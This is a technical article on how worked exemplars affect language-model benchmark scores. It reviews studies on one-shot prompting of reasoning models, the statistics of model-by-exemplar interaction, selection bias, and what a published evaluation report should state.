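
*From Harm to Help* tested whether exemplars would help if their solutions were as thorough as a reasoning model's own. For each test question, the team retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 with long solutions by R1. The models were three Qwen3 models and two distilled from R1, with up to 32 billion parameters. The distilled models were trained on R1's solutions, so the exemplars resembled their training data in style.

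All five models scored lower with exemplars than without, on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Loss with one exemplar | Loss with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

The one-shot losses on AIME amount to about two to five of the 30 questions. Each score averages five runs, or 150 answers, so noise between runs gives the difference between two scores a standard error of at most 5.8 points. A 6-point loss for one model could easily be chance, but a 16-point loss probably isn't. The results agree across five models and two benchmarks, which strengthens the case that the losses are real, though the models all answered the same 30 AIME questions, and extra runs can't make up for having so few.

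The losses may be larger with three exemplars simply because some answers were cut off at the token limit. The team limited the prompt and output together to about 32,000 tokens. Three AIME exemplars, at an average of 6,142 tokens each, take up more than 18,000, leaving roughly 14,000 for the model's own work. The GPQA exemplars were about half as long, and the losses there were smaller. A single AIME exemplar leaves about 26,000 tokens on average, so cut-off answers are less likely to explain the one-shot losses.

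### Copying and failed transfer

The team proposes two causes. The model may treat a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copy its steps, or it may fail to pick out a useful method from the exemplar and apply it.

Their main illustration of copying is unconvincing. The test question asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The exemplar asks for two four-digit numbers that are as close as possible, and its solution splits the same digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The team presents this as an idea misapplied from the exemplar.

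But that conclusion is correct. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even. A difference of 22 would require one group to total 29, which is more than any four of these digits add up to, so the sums must be equal. If the model made a mistake, it was ignoring the other condition, that the last digit must be even.

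The main illustration of failed transfer could equally show the model copying the exemplar. The exemplar lists all the pairs of neighbours it forbids. In the test question, nobody in a row of 16 chairs may sit between two other people, so three consecutive chairs can't all be occupied. The model instead forbade any two neighbours, which is the exemplar's rule.

A physics case fits the second explanation better. The exemplar calculates how far a particle travels before it decays in three steps: working out its lifetime at rest, lengthening that lifetime to account for the particle's speed, and multiplying the result by the speed. The test question needs the same steps, but the model skipped the second. Such cases show that both errors can occur, but they don't show how often they do or whether the model would have made them zero-shot.

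The team also ran an experiment to find out when the harm happens. Let *q* be the test question, *e* the exemplar, *z* the model's reasoning and *y* its final answer. The probability of a particular output is then

*p*(*z*, *y* | *q*, *e*) = *p*(*z* | *q*, *e*) × *p*(*y* | *q*, *z*, *e*)

In an ordinary one-shot prompt, the exemplar can influence both factors. The team let the model reason with the exemplar in the prompt. When the reasoning ended, they removed the exemplar and had the model write the answer from *q* and *z* alone, which changes the second factor to *p*(*y* | *q*, *z*).

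When the exemplar was removed for part of the generation, Qwen3-1.7B and a 7-billion-parameter R1 model scored higher than with the ordinary one-shot prompt but still below zero-shot. The exemplar therefore seems to lower scores both while the model reasons and while it writes the answer. But removing it also frees thousands of tokens, so part of the improvement may come from the extra tokens.

A more elaborate method did beat zero-shot prompting. The model first compares the exemplar with the test question, then extracts useful ideas from the exemplar, and then solves the test question without seeing the exemplar's solution. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 48.0%. But a majority vote over three zero-shot solutions, which also has the model process the question three times, reached 46.7%. On GPQA Diamond, the method beat the vote by at most 0.2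 points for all three models tested. Most of the gain may therefore come from extra computation.

### Short exemplars that raised scores

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* reports large gains from short exemplars. One exemplar takes a few sentences to solve a problem about Kevin Kangaroo, who repeatedly hops a third of the remaining distance to his goal. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems four distilled R1 models solved, calculated from the published percentages.

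| Exemplars | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

The paper concludes that one exemplar works best for all models and datasets. This table covers only one dataset and four of the study's seven models, and R1-7B did as well with four exemplars as with one. For the two biggest models, the gains from zero to one exemplar are too large to dismiss. The differences between one and several exemplars are less certain, because each result comes from a single run on 30 problems.

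The paper attributes the gains partly to less overthinking. Worked examples greatly reduced how often most models stopped to reconsider ("Wait, ..."). But for several models, the phrase "Let's think step by step" reduced it even more without the same gains. With that phrase, R1-7B's average fell from 435 reflections per AIME problem to about 6, yet the model solved only two problems. Fewer reflections alone therefore can't explain the higher scores.

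### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that matters.

| | *From Harm to Help* | *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 and distilled R1 | Distilled R1 and two community models |
| Competition | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 |
| Exemplar | Long R1 solution to a similar problem | Short solution |
| Decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
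| R1-7B, zero-shot | 42.0% | 6.7% |
| Change with one exemplar | −6 to −16 points | +10 to +47 points |

The zero-shot scores, 42.0% in the first study and 6.7% in the second, probably explain most of the disagreement. The two competitions contain different problems, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to account for a gap that large. Even with one exemplar, R1-7B reached only 23.3% in the second study, while in the first it would still have had 26% after the largest one-shot loss.

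The second study's zero-shot prompt for this model consisted of the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer", with no instruction to reason. On MATH, many of the outputs contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, the hundreds of reflections per problem suggest repetition, which greedy decoding can encourage. An example could have helped with both problems, but so might a better zero-shot prompt.

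One model in the study, R1-8B, supports this explanation. It is built on Llama instead of Qwen, and its prompts used the labels "User" and "Assistant", which look more like a conversation. Its zero-shot scores on the two competitions were much higher than those of larger models, and exemplars lowered them.

| Model | AIME 2024, zero-shot | Five exemplars | AMC 2023, zero-shot | Five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
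| R1-8B | 36.7% | 23.3% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| R1-14B | 6.7% | 33.0% | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| R1-32B | 10.0% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 57.5% |

R1-8B also lost 9 points on GSM8K, though it gained 2 on MATH and 22 on a small set of questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The labels may not be the cause, since the underlying model differs too. Still, the pattern fits the idea that exemplars help when the zero-shot prompt fails to start the model's usual reasoning, and can hurt when the prompt does start it.

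Scoring may also contribute. When an output didn't follow the required format, the first study asked the model for its final answer again, which limits the losses from unreadable answers. The second study's exemplars end with "The answer is", so they may have made answers easier to extract as well as helped the model solve the problems.

The effects of an exemplar's length and its similarity to the test question remain confounded. To separate them, an evaluator could run one model with a short and a long solution to a similar problem, then with a short and a long solution to an unrelated one. These four runs and a zero-shot run would all need the model's normal conversation format, several samples per question and an output limit high enough for complete answers.

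Results for stronger models are inconclusive. In Wen and colleagues' olympiad test, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whether a retrieved exemplar helped on average depended on the grader.

### A one-shot test on chest X-rays

*MI-CXR* (Cho, Han and Do, 2026) tested one exemplar on a very different task. A model sees five chest X-rays from one patient, taken on different visits, and answers a multiple-choice question about how the patient's condition changed. The benchmark has 5,311 questions with five options each, so random guessing would score 20%. The exemplar always had the same question type as the test question.

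| Model | Zero-shot | "Let's think step by step" | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 41.2% | 39.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 41.8% | 38.1% | 36.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 29.9% | 27.2% | 28.8% |

All three models lost accuracy with the exemplar. If the runs covered the whole benchmark and the exemplar switched half of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of each loss would be about 1 point. InternVL's 5.2-point loss is much larger than that, but the other two losses could be due to chance. InternVL also lost its lead over GPT-5.2 when the exemplar was added.

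Cho and colleagues suggest that the example's additional images may dilute the model's attention. But on questions about which described change really occurred between two visits, scores rose with the example, from 43.8% to 47.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 57.1% to 58.9% for InternVL.

This is weak evidence about worked solutions because the models had to output a single letter. GPT-5.2 can also run with or without long reasoning, so the result may not hold for its other settings. Still, the result shows that a recent model can lose accuracy even when the exemplar matches the type of question.

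### A rule for each type of model

The evidence supports different starting points for the three types of model.

| Model | Main prompt | Reason to add another run |
|---|---|---|
| Base | One-shot, with the same exemplar for every question | A zero-shot run shows how much the model depends on the exemplar |
| Instruction-tuned | Zero-shot, with a request to reason and a stated answer format | A one-shot run shows whether an exemplar adds anything |
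| Reasoning | Zero-shot, in the developer's conversation format, with a stated answer format | A one-shot run is worthwhile if the task is hard to describe or the exemplar raised scores on separate questions |

Only the base model needs an exemplar to show it the task. For a reasoning model, the instruction should specify what kind of answer is required and leave out "think step by step". Anthropic warns that some Claude models might decline a prompt to write out their reasoning, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer.

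Before adding a worked example to a reasoning model's prompt, an evaluator should read some of the zero-shot outputs. If they are nearly empty, repetitive or cut off, the conversation format, decoding settings or token limit probably needs fixing first. Otherwise, the example may raise the score just by making up for a faulty test setup.

If the zero-shot outputs look normal, the evaluator can try the exemplar on questions that aren't part of the benchmark. If scores improve on those questions, it is worth doing a one-shot run on the benchmark as well as the zero-shot run. If the exemplar only has to demonstrate an unusual layout, one that shows just the format is safer than a retrieved problem, because it gives the model little to copy.

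### What different prompts cost

OpenAI, in *Prompt engineering*, notes that reasoning models and its other GPT models may need different prompts. Following that advice gives each model a fairer chance, but the difference between their scores then includes the effect of the prompts. Two models from *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* show how much this can matter on AIME 2024:

| Comparison | R1-8B | R1-32B | Leader |
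|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero-shot | 36.7% | 10.0% | R1-8B by 26.7 points |
| Both with five exemplars | 23.3% | 43.3% | R1-32B by 20.0 points |
| Each with the better of the two | 36.7% | 43.3% | R1-32B by 6.6 points |

The last row is closest to what each model can do, but it doesn't compare the models under the same conditions. Luck also raises its scores, because each model's better prompt was chosen using those same scores.

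Evaluators can't always use identical prompts. The second study's "Let's think step by step" prompt puts those words at the start of the model's reply. Anthropic no longer allows this with Claude 4.6 and later models, and requests that try it return an error. An evaluator can put the words in the user's message instead, but that is a different prompt. Even the two "zero-shot" prompts in the table differed, since one used "User" and "Assistant" and the other used "Question" and "Answer".

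## Comparing models that react differently to the same example

Giving every model the same exemplar removes only the part of the exemplar's effect that the models share. If an exemplar raises every model's score by 3 points, those points cancel when an evaluator subtracts one score from another, but any differences in how much each model gains remain. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 7 points more than GPT-4o from closely matching exemplars, and a reader who saw only the final scores would mistake those points for a difference in ability.

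### What cancels and what remains

Let *D*(*e*, *q*) be model A's mark minus model B's on question *q* with exemplar *e*. It is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, and it has four parts:

*D*(*e*, *q*) = *δ* + *g*(*e*) + *h*(*q*) + *r*(*e*, *q*)

Here *δ* is A's average lead over all the exemplars and questions that the evaluator might have used. The model-by-exemplar interaction, *g*(*e*), is the amount by which exemplar *e* changes that lead. Similarly, *h*(*q*) is the amount by which question *q* changes it, since some questions suit one model better than the other. The remainder, *r*(*e*, *q*), includes noise between runs. Anything that helps both models equally cancels out.

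If the evaluator draws *K* exemplars and *n* questions at random and runs both models on every combination, the variance of the mean difference is

σ²(*g*)/*K* + σ²(*h*)/*n* + σ²(*r*)/(*Kn*)

Adding questions to the benchmark shrinks the second and third terms but not the interaction term, σ²(*g*)/*K*. With only one exemplar, the variance of the comparison therefore includes the full interaction variance, σ²(*g*).

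*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same result for benchmarks that a language model grades. A judge may favour some systems over others, and only adding more judges, not more test items, reduces the variance this causes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same reasoning to prompts.

Messing also estimated an interaction of this kind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, using data from 17 models and six harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published error bars did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but they overlapped for all 16 once Messing accounted for the harness. Part of that change arose because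 the published bars also left out the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks. Switching harnesses also changes more than switching exemplars does, so 3.5 points is only a rough guide to the size of a model-by-exemplar interaction.

### A worked comparison

Here are invented scores for two models with five exemplars on the same 1,000 questions.

| Exemplar | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
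| 1 | 74% | 70% | 4 |
| 2 | 71% | 72% | −1 |
| 3 | 66% | 69% | −3 |
| 4 | 73% | 68% | 5 |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Mean | 71% | 70% | 1 |

The five leads have a standard deviation of 3.39 points, so their mean has a standard error of 3.39 / √5 = 1.52. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the mean lead is 1 ± 2.78 × 1.52, or −3.2 to 5.2 points. This interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better.

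An evaluator who ran only exemplar 1 would reach a different conclusion. Suppose A alone solved 160 of the questions and B alone solved 120. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual questions, because two models tend to find the same questions hard. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only A and only B solved, the standard error is

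√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(280 − 1.6) / 1,000 = 1.67 points

A's lead of 4 points is 2.4 standard errors, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.3 points, so it looks significant. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a larger standard error of 2.01 points.

The calculation is correct, but it accounts only for the variation from asking new questions with the same exemplar. Ten times as many questions would make the interval more misleading. If the lead stayed at 4 points, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 5, even further from the five-exemplar average of 1. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. The 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt covered the average over all judges and prompts about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

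The interval from five exemplars covers new exemplars on these 1,000 questions, but not new questions. All five leads come from the same questions, so a question set that happens to favour A raises all of them together without increasing their spread. To cover new questions as well, the evaluator has to add σ²(*h*)/*n* to the squared standard error. If exemplar 1 is typical, that term is at most 1.67², so the full standard error is between 1.52 and √(1.52² + 1.67²) = 2.25 points.

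### Four protocols

Evaluators can deal with the exemplar in four ways, and each one estimates a different lead.

| Protocol | What the comparison estimates | A's lead in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed exemplar for all models | The lead with that exemplar | Anything from −3 to 5 |
| A random sample of exemplars, the same for all models | The average lead over the pool | 1, with an interval of −3.2 to 5.2 |
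| The best exemplar for each model | The lead when someone tunes each prompt | 2 (74% against 72%) |
| No exemplar | The zero-shot lead | Needs a separate run |

Using **one fixed exemplar** for every model requires the fewest runs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this protocol in *EffiReason-Bench* to compare methods for shortening models' reasoning. For tests with 1, 4, 8 and 12 exemplars, they had GPT-4o draft the exemplars and people check them. They then fixed one list for each dataset and number of exemplars, and reused it for every method and model "to eliminate sampling variance". A different list could still change the differences between methods, and results from a single list don't show by how much.

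They found that on CSQA, a method that writes an outline and then expands it overtook ordinary chain-of-thought at 4, 8 and 12 exemplars. They suggest that more exemplars teach the model the outline's structure. But they tested only one list of exemplars at each number, so the particular exemplars could also explain the change.

*S-GRADES* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models grade students' work, randomly drew its exemplars for one set of essays three times. The scores measure agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect.

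| Model | Mean | Standard deviation over three draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9520 | 0.0047 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.9450 | 0.0111 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.9397 | 0.0099 |

*S-GRADES* concludes that the choice of exemplars hardly matters. That is fair for the scores themselves, but Llama leads GPT-4o Mini by only 0.0053, about half of either model's standard deviation. The published figures don't include the difference between the two models on each draw, so we can't tell whether that lead is consistent.

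The average also depends on the pool the exemplars are drawn from. One model may score higher than another with short exemplars from a textbook but lower with long ones from a reasoning model, so the evaluator has to decide which exemplars count as typical before drawing any.

Comparing models using the best exemplar for each one suits a company that will tune its prompt to whichever model it buys. The main drawback is that luck affects which exemplar scores highest.

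Comparing models zero-shot avoids differences in how they react to the example, but it can't show how they compare when given one. Zero-shot scores still depend on the wording of the instruction, to which models also react differently.

### The cost of choosing the best

If an evaluator tests five exemplars whose scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the five will score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average. This figure rises to 1.54 for the best of ten and 1.87 for the best of twenty.

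In the worked case, model A's scores have a standard deviation of 3.08 points and model B's 1.58, so picking the best of five exemplars has an expected gain of 3.6 points for A and 1.8 for B. Two models with the same average would appear 1.7 points apart because one reacts more strongly to the exemplar.

How much of the gain is an error depends on why the scores differ. If the exemplars are equally good and only noise separates them, all of it is. If some exemplars really are better, the best score is too high by about

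1.16 × (noise variance) / (standard deviation of the observed scores)

Noise here means the part of a score that would change with a new set of questions. If swapping the exemplar changes whether the answer is marked correct on a fifth of 1,000 questions, each score has about 1 point of noise. The best of A's five scores would then overestimate that exemplar's score on new questions by about 0.4 points, and the rest of its 3.6-point lead over an average exemplar would be real. On a 30-question test like AIME, both the noise and the overestimate are far larger.

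Developers can exploit this effect. Messing cites Llama 4, whose developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top scorer. He estimates that picking the best of 27 would add 56 rating points if scores came from a single judge and prompt, but 32 if they were averaged over three judges and five prompts.

The remedy is to test the pool of exemplars on a separate development set, made up of questions that aren't in the benchmark, and then run each model on the benchmark with only its best exemplar. The resulting score has no selection bias, even if that exemplar did best on the development questions by chance. For a fair comparison, every model should have the same pool, the same development questions and the same number of attempts. With five exemplars and 500 development questions, this requires 2,500 extra answers per model.

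A development set of that size often won't identify the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 zero-shot prompts on three small models, using five random subsets of each benchmark. On subsets of 200 GSM8K questions, the prompt that came first most often did so in only two of the five subsets for two of the models, and in three for the other. Yet the full rankings agreed well across subsets, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for those two models. Mostly, the prompts that changed places had similar scores, so choosing the wrong one of them would lower the score only slightly.

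Du and colleagues recommend a more cautious rule that subtracts a penalty for variability from each prompt's mean score and picks the prompt with the highest result. They report that it matched or beat the plain mean on GSM8K, but in their table it did better in three of nine cases, worse in two and the same in four, so the evidence for it is weak.

Du and colleagues' scores also look too low. With prompts chosen by the plain mean, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.1% on subsets of 200 GSM8K questions, while Huang and colleagues report 90.6% for the same model with ordinary chain-of-thought in *EffiReason-Bench*. The gap suggests that Du and colleagues' setup cut off or misread many correct answers, so their rankings may partly reflect which prompts produced output the setup could score.

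### Evaluating over many prompts

Most research on averaging over prompts varies the instruction, not the exemplar, but the same statistics apply. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) collected around 5,000 paraphrased instructions for 25 tasks, added human-written ones for 14 more, and tested up to 16 open models on each task. It measured how similar the model rankings were across instructions using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

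They also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had a pair of paraphrases that ranked the models in largely opposite orders. But each task had 175 to 240 paraphrases on average, which makes at least 15,000 pairs, and every score came from only 100 questions, so chance alone would produce some very different rankings. Kendall's *W* is better evidence because it uses all the paraphrases.

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three ways to summarize a model's scores:

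- The average over all prompts is for developers who want to describe a model in general.
- The maximum is for someone who will tune the prompt for one application. They advise checking the winning prompt on new questions.
- A combined score, maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)), is for platforms that need a model to be both capable and consistent.

The choice of measure can matter a great deal. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first with a maximum of 74%, but their averages were only 17% and 15%. In the worked case above, A leads by 1 point on the average, 2 on the maximum and 1.2 on the combined score.

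Models tend to score higher with a benchmark's original instruction than with paraphrases of it. In tests of four OpenAI models, the score with the original instruction was higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. The researchers estimated these averages with little computation by giving each question a randomly chosen paraphrase and repeating the whole test 20 times.

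*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates the score of each prompt in a pool without running every prompt on every question.

1. Choose a small share of the prompt-question pairs, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts.
2. Run the model on those pairs and mark the answers.
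3. Fit a formula in which the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *β*))), where *θ* measures how good the prompt is and *β* how hard the question is. More elaborate versions predict *θ* from the prompt's text.
4. Estimate each prompt's score from its actual marks and, for the questions it didn't get, the predicted probabilities.

A model's scores across many prompts form a distribution. Polo and colleagues suggest reading its median as typical performance, its 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and its 5th percentile as what a novice might get. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they estimated the distribution over 100 prompts using about as much computation as running two.

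An evaluator could use the same method with a pool of 100 exemplars. However, the simple formula assumes that a good prompt is equally good for every question, and exemplars often help on some questions and hurt on others. The formula also treats each model separately. Two models' medians may come from different exemplars, so comparing the medians loses the advantage of pairing. The evaluator should give both models the same exemplar-question pairs and keep the mark for each pair.

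Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models with all 100 prompts on the whole of MMLU. Scores averaged over the subjects varied little between prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst prompt was typically about 10 points, and different models didn't favour the same prompts. This suggests that most of the prompt effect is an interaction between prompt and model, which doesn't cancel when models are compared on the same prompt.

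Noise could account for much of this result. A subject has about 250 questions on average. If switching prompts randomly changed whether one answer in ten was marked correct, the best of 100 prompts would still score about 7 points higher than the worst, and the best prompts would differ from model to model.

### How much of the disagreement comes from scoring

Some of the interaction between model and example may disappear with a better rule for extracting answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with a language model as the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between the model rankings that different templates produced. For the multiple-choice sets, both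 columns cover the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Usual rules | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On MATH, the judge made no difference because the rules already checked whether two expressions were equal. The choice of exemplar should therefore cause fewer spurious ranking changes in mathematics if the scoring program is good.

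The case is weaker for hard questions. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA when the judge scores the answers, but that figure includes three commercial models that the usual rules couldn't score. For the four models scored by both methods, the correlation under the judge is 0.50, so the templates still disagree considerably.

Average scores can also stay stable while the marks on individual questions change. When people graded one model's answers to 50 MATH questions, 68% of the questions got the same mark with all 12 templates. On GPQA, the share was 52%. The changes mostly balanced out in the totals, so they are less of a concern for rankings on a large benchmark than on a small one.

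Two studies from 2026 found in their own tests that scoring problems can exaggerate a prompt's effect on accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five small models were asked for chain-of-thought on ARC-Challenge, and their accuracy fell from 70.5–89.7% to 9.8–19.8%. Changing only the scoring program recovered most of the loss. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the choice among four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. A fifth prompt didn't ask for a letter, and many of its answers were cut off. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

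Moving the instruction away from the sentence to be classified lowered accuracy much more for some models than for others. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models on two benchmarks, and accuracy fell in all ten combinations, by 6 to 47 points. On film reviews, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini both scored about 92% with the instruction next to the review. With the instruction moved, Phi scored 86.0% and Gemma 48.8%. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models continue a lone sentence instead of classifying it, but they didn't test this. If they are right, some of the additional wrong answers may contain no label.

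On the two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved scores by at most 6.3 points in either direction. Model size didn't predict how much a model's score varied between prompts, so evaluators have to measure how each model they are comparing responds to the different prompts.

### How many exemplars to run

The number of exemplars affects the width of the interval through both the standard error and the degrees of freedom. With the spread from the worked case, two exemplars would give a useless interval of ±30 points, three would give ±8.4, five ±4.2, ten ±2.4 and twenty ±1.6.

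With a limited budget, however, an evaluator does better to divide the questions among the exemplars, as in PromptEval's first step, than to run every exemplar on every question. Both models get each question with the same exemplar. The table compares the options, using the variances from the worked case and assuming that half of exemplar 1's question-level variance belongs to *h* and half to *r*. The standard errors account for sampling both new exemplars and new questions.

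| Design | Answers per model | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 exemplar on all 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 5 exemplars on the same 200 questions | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 5 exemplars on 200 different questions each | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 20 exemplars on 50 different questions each | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 1 exemplar on all 1,000 questions, five times | 5,000 | 3.4 at best |
| 5 exemplars on all 1,000 questions | 5,000 | 1.9 |
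| 100 exemplars, 5 for each question | 5,000 | 1.3 |

Dividing the questions among 20 exemplars halves the standard error compared with using one exemplar for all of them, and takes no more computation. The standard error is slightly lower than when every question is run with five exemplars, which takes five times as much computation. Questions that share an exemplar also share its effect on the lead, so the evaluator should group the questions by exemplar and use the clustered standard error that Miller gives for related questions.

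With only 50 questions per exemplar, one model's lead over the other with any single exemplar would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell which exemplars suited which model. Finding that out would require testing both models with every exemplar on every question.

Extra runs are more useful with different exemplars than with the same one repeated. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, noise between runs is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging many runs cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. With one fixed exemplar, the same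 method would measure one model's lead with that exemplar very precisely, but it would not reduce the error that arises because the lead varies between exemplars. Changing the exemplar on each run averages out both this error and the noise between runs.

The best split between questions and prompts depends on the size of the interaction, which Messing recommends estimating with a small pilot. In his MMLU data the prompts mattered little, so the best plan was to add questions until they ran out and only then add prompts. That roughly halved the error compared with using one prompt. But a pilot with very few exemplars can mislead. With five exemplars, the estimated spread of 3.39 points in the leads is compatible with a true spread of 2.0 to 9.7 points. Ten exemplars with the same estimate would narrow that range to 2.3 to 6.2 points.

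For two models and a benchmark of about 1,000 questions, these figures suggest the following.

- With a budget of one answer per question, divide the questions among at least 20 exemplars.
- With five answers per question, draw five different exemplars for each question from a pool of 50 or more. If each exemplar's own score matters, run five exemplars on everything and accept a wider interval.
- With ten or more, run at least ten exemplars on the full benchmark, which gives both a usable interval and a fair estimate of the interaction.

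Beyond that, the number of questions limits the precision of the comparison. Even with unlimited exemplars, 1,000 questions leave a standard error of about 1.2 points in this example, so adding exemplars would never make a 1-point lead convincing.

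## Reporting a one-shot score and checking a published one

A reader needs to know the full setup to reproduce a score, but published scores often come with little of this information. In *Is the gsm8k evaluated few-shot (no CoT)?*, the Hugging Face user imone asked why Llama 2 70B scored 56.8% on GSM8K in its developer's paper but 33.9% on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The user suspected that the leaderboard's exemplars had no written reasoning. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the developers of a popular evaluation program, also criticizes the lack of detail in published evaluations.

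Stating the number of exemplars isn't enough to make scores comparable. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collects published ARC-Challenge scores from six sources. In one, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B score 59.4% and 60.2%. In another, they score 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 exemplars, but the first compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, while the second had the models choose a letter.

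### A sample entry

Here is what a report could print for an invented model tested with the Elsa exemplar.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and benchmark | Model A, November 2026 version; all 1,319 GSM8K test questions |
| Exemplar text | Full text of the Elsa exemplar, ending "The answer is 12." with no colon |
| Source | Zhou and colleagues' plain chain-of-thought prompt |
| How chosen | Before any runs, without looking at scores |
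| Chat template | The model's default; exemplar question as a user message, its solution as the model's reply, then the test question as a new user message |
| Instruction | "Reason step by step and end with 'The answer is' and a number.", at the start of the first user message |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, one run per exemplar |
| Token limit | 1,024 output tokens; 9 answers (0.7%) reached it |
| Answer extraction | Number after the last "The answer is", otherwise the last number; unreadable answers count as wrong |
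| Exemplars tried | Ten: this one and nine random GSM8K training problems, with their endings changed to "The answer is" |
| Score | 86.3% (1,138 correct) |
| Spread over the ten | Mean 85.1%, standard deviation 1.4 points, range 82.6% to 87.0% |
| Zero-shot score | 85.7%, with the same instruction |

The last three rows show that this exemplar did slightly better than average. Someone who repeats the test with a different exemplar should expect about 85%, not 86.3%. This exemplar's advantage over zero-shot prompting is too small to mean much.

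The published exemplar has to match the one used in the prompt exactly, including spaces and line breaks. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each answer letter in their prompts. The safest approach is to publish the complete input for one test question, exactly as the model receives it.

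A chat template is the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. The exemplar can go in an earlier exchange, as in the sample entry, or in the same message as the test question. EvalScope, an evaluation program, puts exemplars in the same message as the question and introduces them as examples of "how to solve similar problems". The two placements produce different prompts, though both are one-shot if they contain one exemplar.

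### What evaluation code does by default

Many published scores come from shared evaluation programs, which use default settings for anything the evaluator doesn't specify. One of the best known is lm-evaluation-harness, maintained by the research group EleutherAI, which released *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) in May. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the program uses no exemplars unless the evaluator or the task's settings file turns them on. When it does use exemplars, it picks them at random by default, but a task can be set to use the first few in the data or its own list.

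*GSM8K Evaluation Protocol*, by joaquincampo, lists five exemplars for the harness's standard GSM8K task and eight for its chain-of-thought task. Wei and colleagues wrote the eight. A file titled *MATH* describes the harness's four-exemplar task for MATH, which uses exemplars from Google's Minerva model. For MGSM, the harness has separate tasks for direct answers and for reasoning in the question's language.

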